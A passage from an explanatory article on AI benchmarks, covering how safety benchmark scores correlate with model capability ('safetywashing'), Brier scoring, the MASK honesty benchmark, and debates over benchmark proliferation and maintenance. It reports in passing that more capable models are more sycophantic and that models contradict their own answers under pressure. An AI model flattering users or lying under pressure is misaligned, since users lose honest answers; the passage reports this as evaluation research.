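| QuALITY | Questions about long texts, used in research on supervising models | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognizing moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Quality of conversation | 0.79 |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors' preferences | 0.62 |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of different groups | 0.33 |
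| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 0.29 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Avoiding prejudiced guesses | −0.37 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |

The ordinary capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another. TruthfulQA is therefore at least as closely correlated with capability as a typical capability benchmark. A company could train a larger model and present the resulting rise in its TruthfulQA score as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. Negative correlations are more worrying for safety, but the benchmarks that show them are more useful. More capable models repeated users' opinions more often, so making models more capable will not solve that problem.

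The choice of scoring rule can decide which kind of benchmark one gets. Suppose model A says it is 90% sure of each answer and is right 90% of the time, while model B says 60% and is right 60% of the time. Both express their uncertainty perfectly. The Brier score, a common measure for this, averages the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong):

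A: 0.9 × (1 − 0.9)² + 0.1 × (0 − 0.9)² = 0.09

B: 0.6 × (1 − 0.6)² + 0.4 × (0 − 0.6)² = 0.24

Lower scores are better, so A gets the better score just because it is more accurate. Among the language models in the experiments, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while a measure that only compares stated confidence with actual accuracy had a correlation of 0.20.

Clear instructions from a benchmark's creators do not prevent misuse. Besides its ambiguous questions, BBQ contains questions whose answers are in the text, which its creators included for comparison. Scores on the comparison questions have a correlation of 0.77 with capability, yet Google DeepMind has reported them as a measure of safety.

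A benchmark with a high correlation can still be useful, since a model that repeats fewer misconceptions is better in that respect, whatever the cause. But it is a poor way to steer research, because people can raise the score without doing any work on safety. The correlations might be lower among leading models, because the sample ranged from large models to tiny ones, which do badly on almost everything. With only 26 models, a correlation of 0.33 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.1 to 0.6. The evidence clearly shows a difference between the correlations for TruthfulQA and sycophancy, but not between those for Chatbot Arena and Discrim-Eval.

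Ren and colleagues recommend reporting how strongly new safety benchmarks correlate with capability. Safety researchers could also compare models of equal capability, much as researchers do when they measure effective robustness to distribution shift.

In 2025, Richard Ren and others released MASK, a benchmark designed to measure honesty separately from accuracy. It asks a model a factual question neutrally, then pressures the model to give a different answer. A model counts as dishonest if it contradicts its neutral answer, whether or not that answer was correct. Larger models were more accurate on MASK but not more honest. Overlap between measures remains a problem elsewhere, since scores on the cybersecurity benchmarks from 2026 still mostly followed a single common factor.

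### Are there already too many benchmarks?

The opposite view is that the field has plenty of benchmarks and should reward better ones and the work of maintaining them. Even before the NeurIPS track began adding hundreds of papers a year, researchers had stopped reporting results on many existing benchmarks or had never started. In 2025, 84% of the track's accepted papers introduced new datasets. Every new benchmark also takes time and computing power to run and makes results harder to compare across papers.

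Despite the large total, some subjects still lack benchmarks, such as clinicians' paperwork. Vanschoren says that most AI communities are using fewer datasets over time, with language models perhaps an exception, and wants people at poorer institutions to be able to build good datasets. So researchers make enough benchmarks overall but too few in particular subjects, and giving credit for the number of benchmarks would not direct anyone to those subjects.

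Maintenance is the clearest case of unrewarded work. Researchers get credit for the paper that introduces a benchmark, but broken links, wrong labels and new ways of cheating turn up later. Even WILDS, with its good software and well-known creators, has had trouble keeping its data available. In *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking*, Longjohn, Kelly and colleagues (2024) suggest that the sites that store datasets could provide part of the solution, including better documentation and less reliance on a few popular datasets. More than 80% of the papers that the NeurIPS track accepted in 2025 used one of four large hosting sites, which keeps the files available but still leaves someone to correct the labels.

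The track's new scope gives some credit for such corrections, since papers that audit or repair old benchmarks can now compete with papers that introduce new ones. NeurIPS has also suggested that papers might have to include a section on "demonstrated impact", which would suit established benchmarks better than new ones. In 2009 ImageNet's creators had only a few early experiments to offer, and a strict reviewer could have rejected their paper for lack of impact. Prizes for benchmarks that have proved useful after five or ten years avoid this problem, but they come too late to help anyone get started.

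How much credit annotators deserve depends on what they contribute. Hendrycks and Woodside think the main difficulty is finding an idea that works as a benchmark, and that producing the data afterwards is "mostly grunt work". This is a fair description of deciding whether a photograph shows a whippet. ImageNet would not exist without the people who did this work, but better pay would probably be worth more to them than a mention in the paper. Writing a question that only a few specialists can answer is more than grunt work. Humanity's Last Exam offered its question writers authorship as well as prize money, and about a thousand people contributed.
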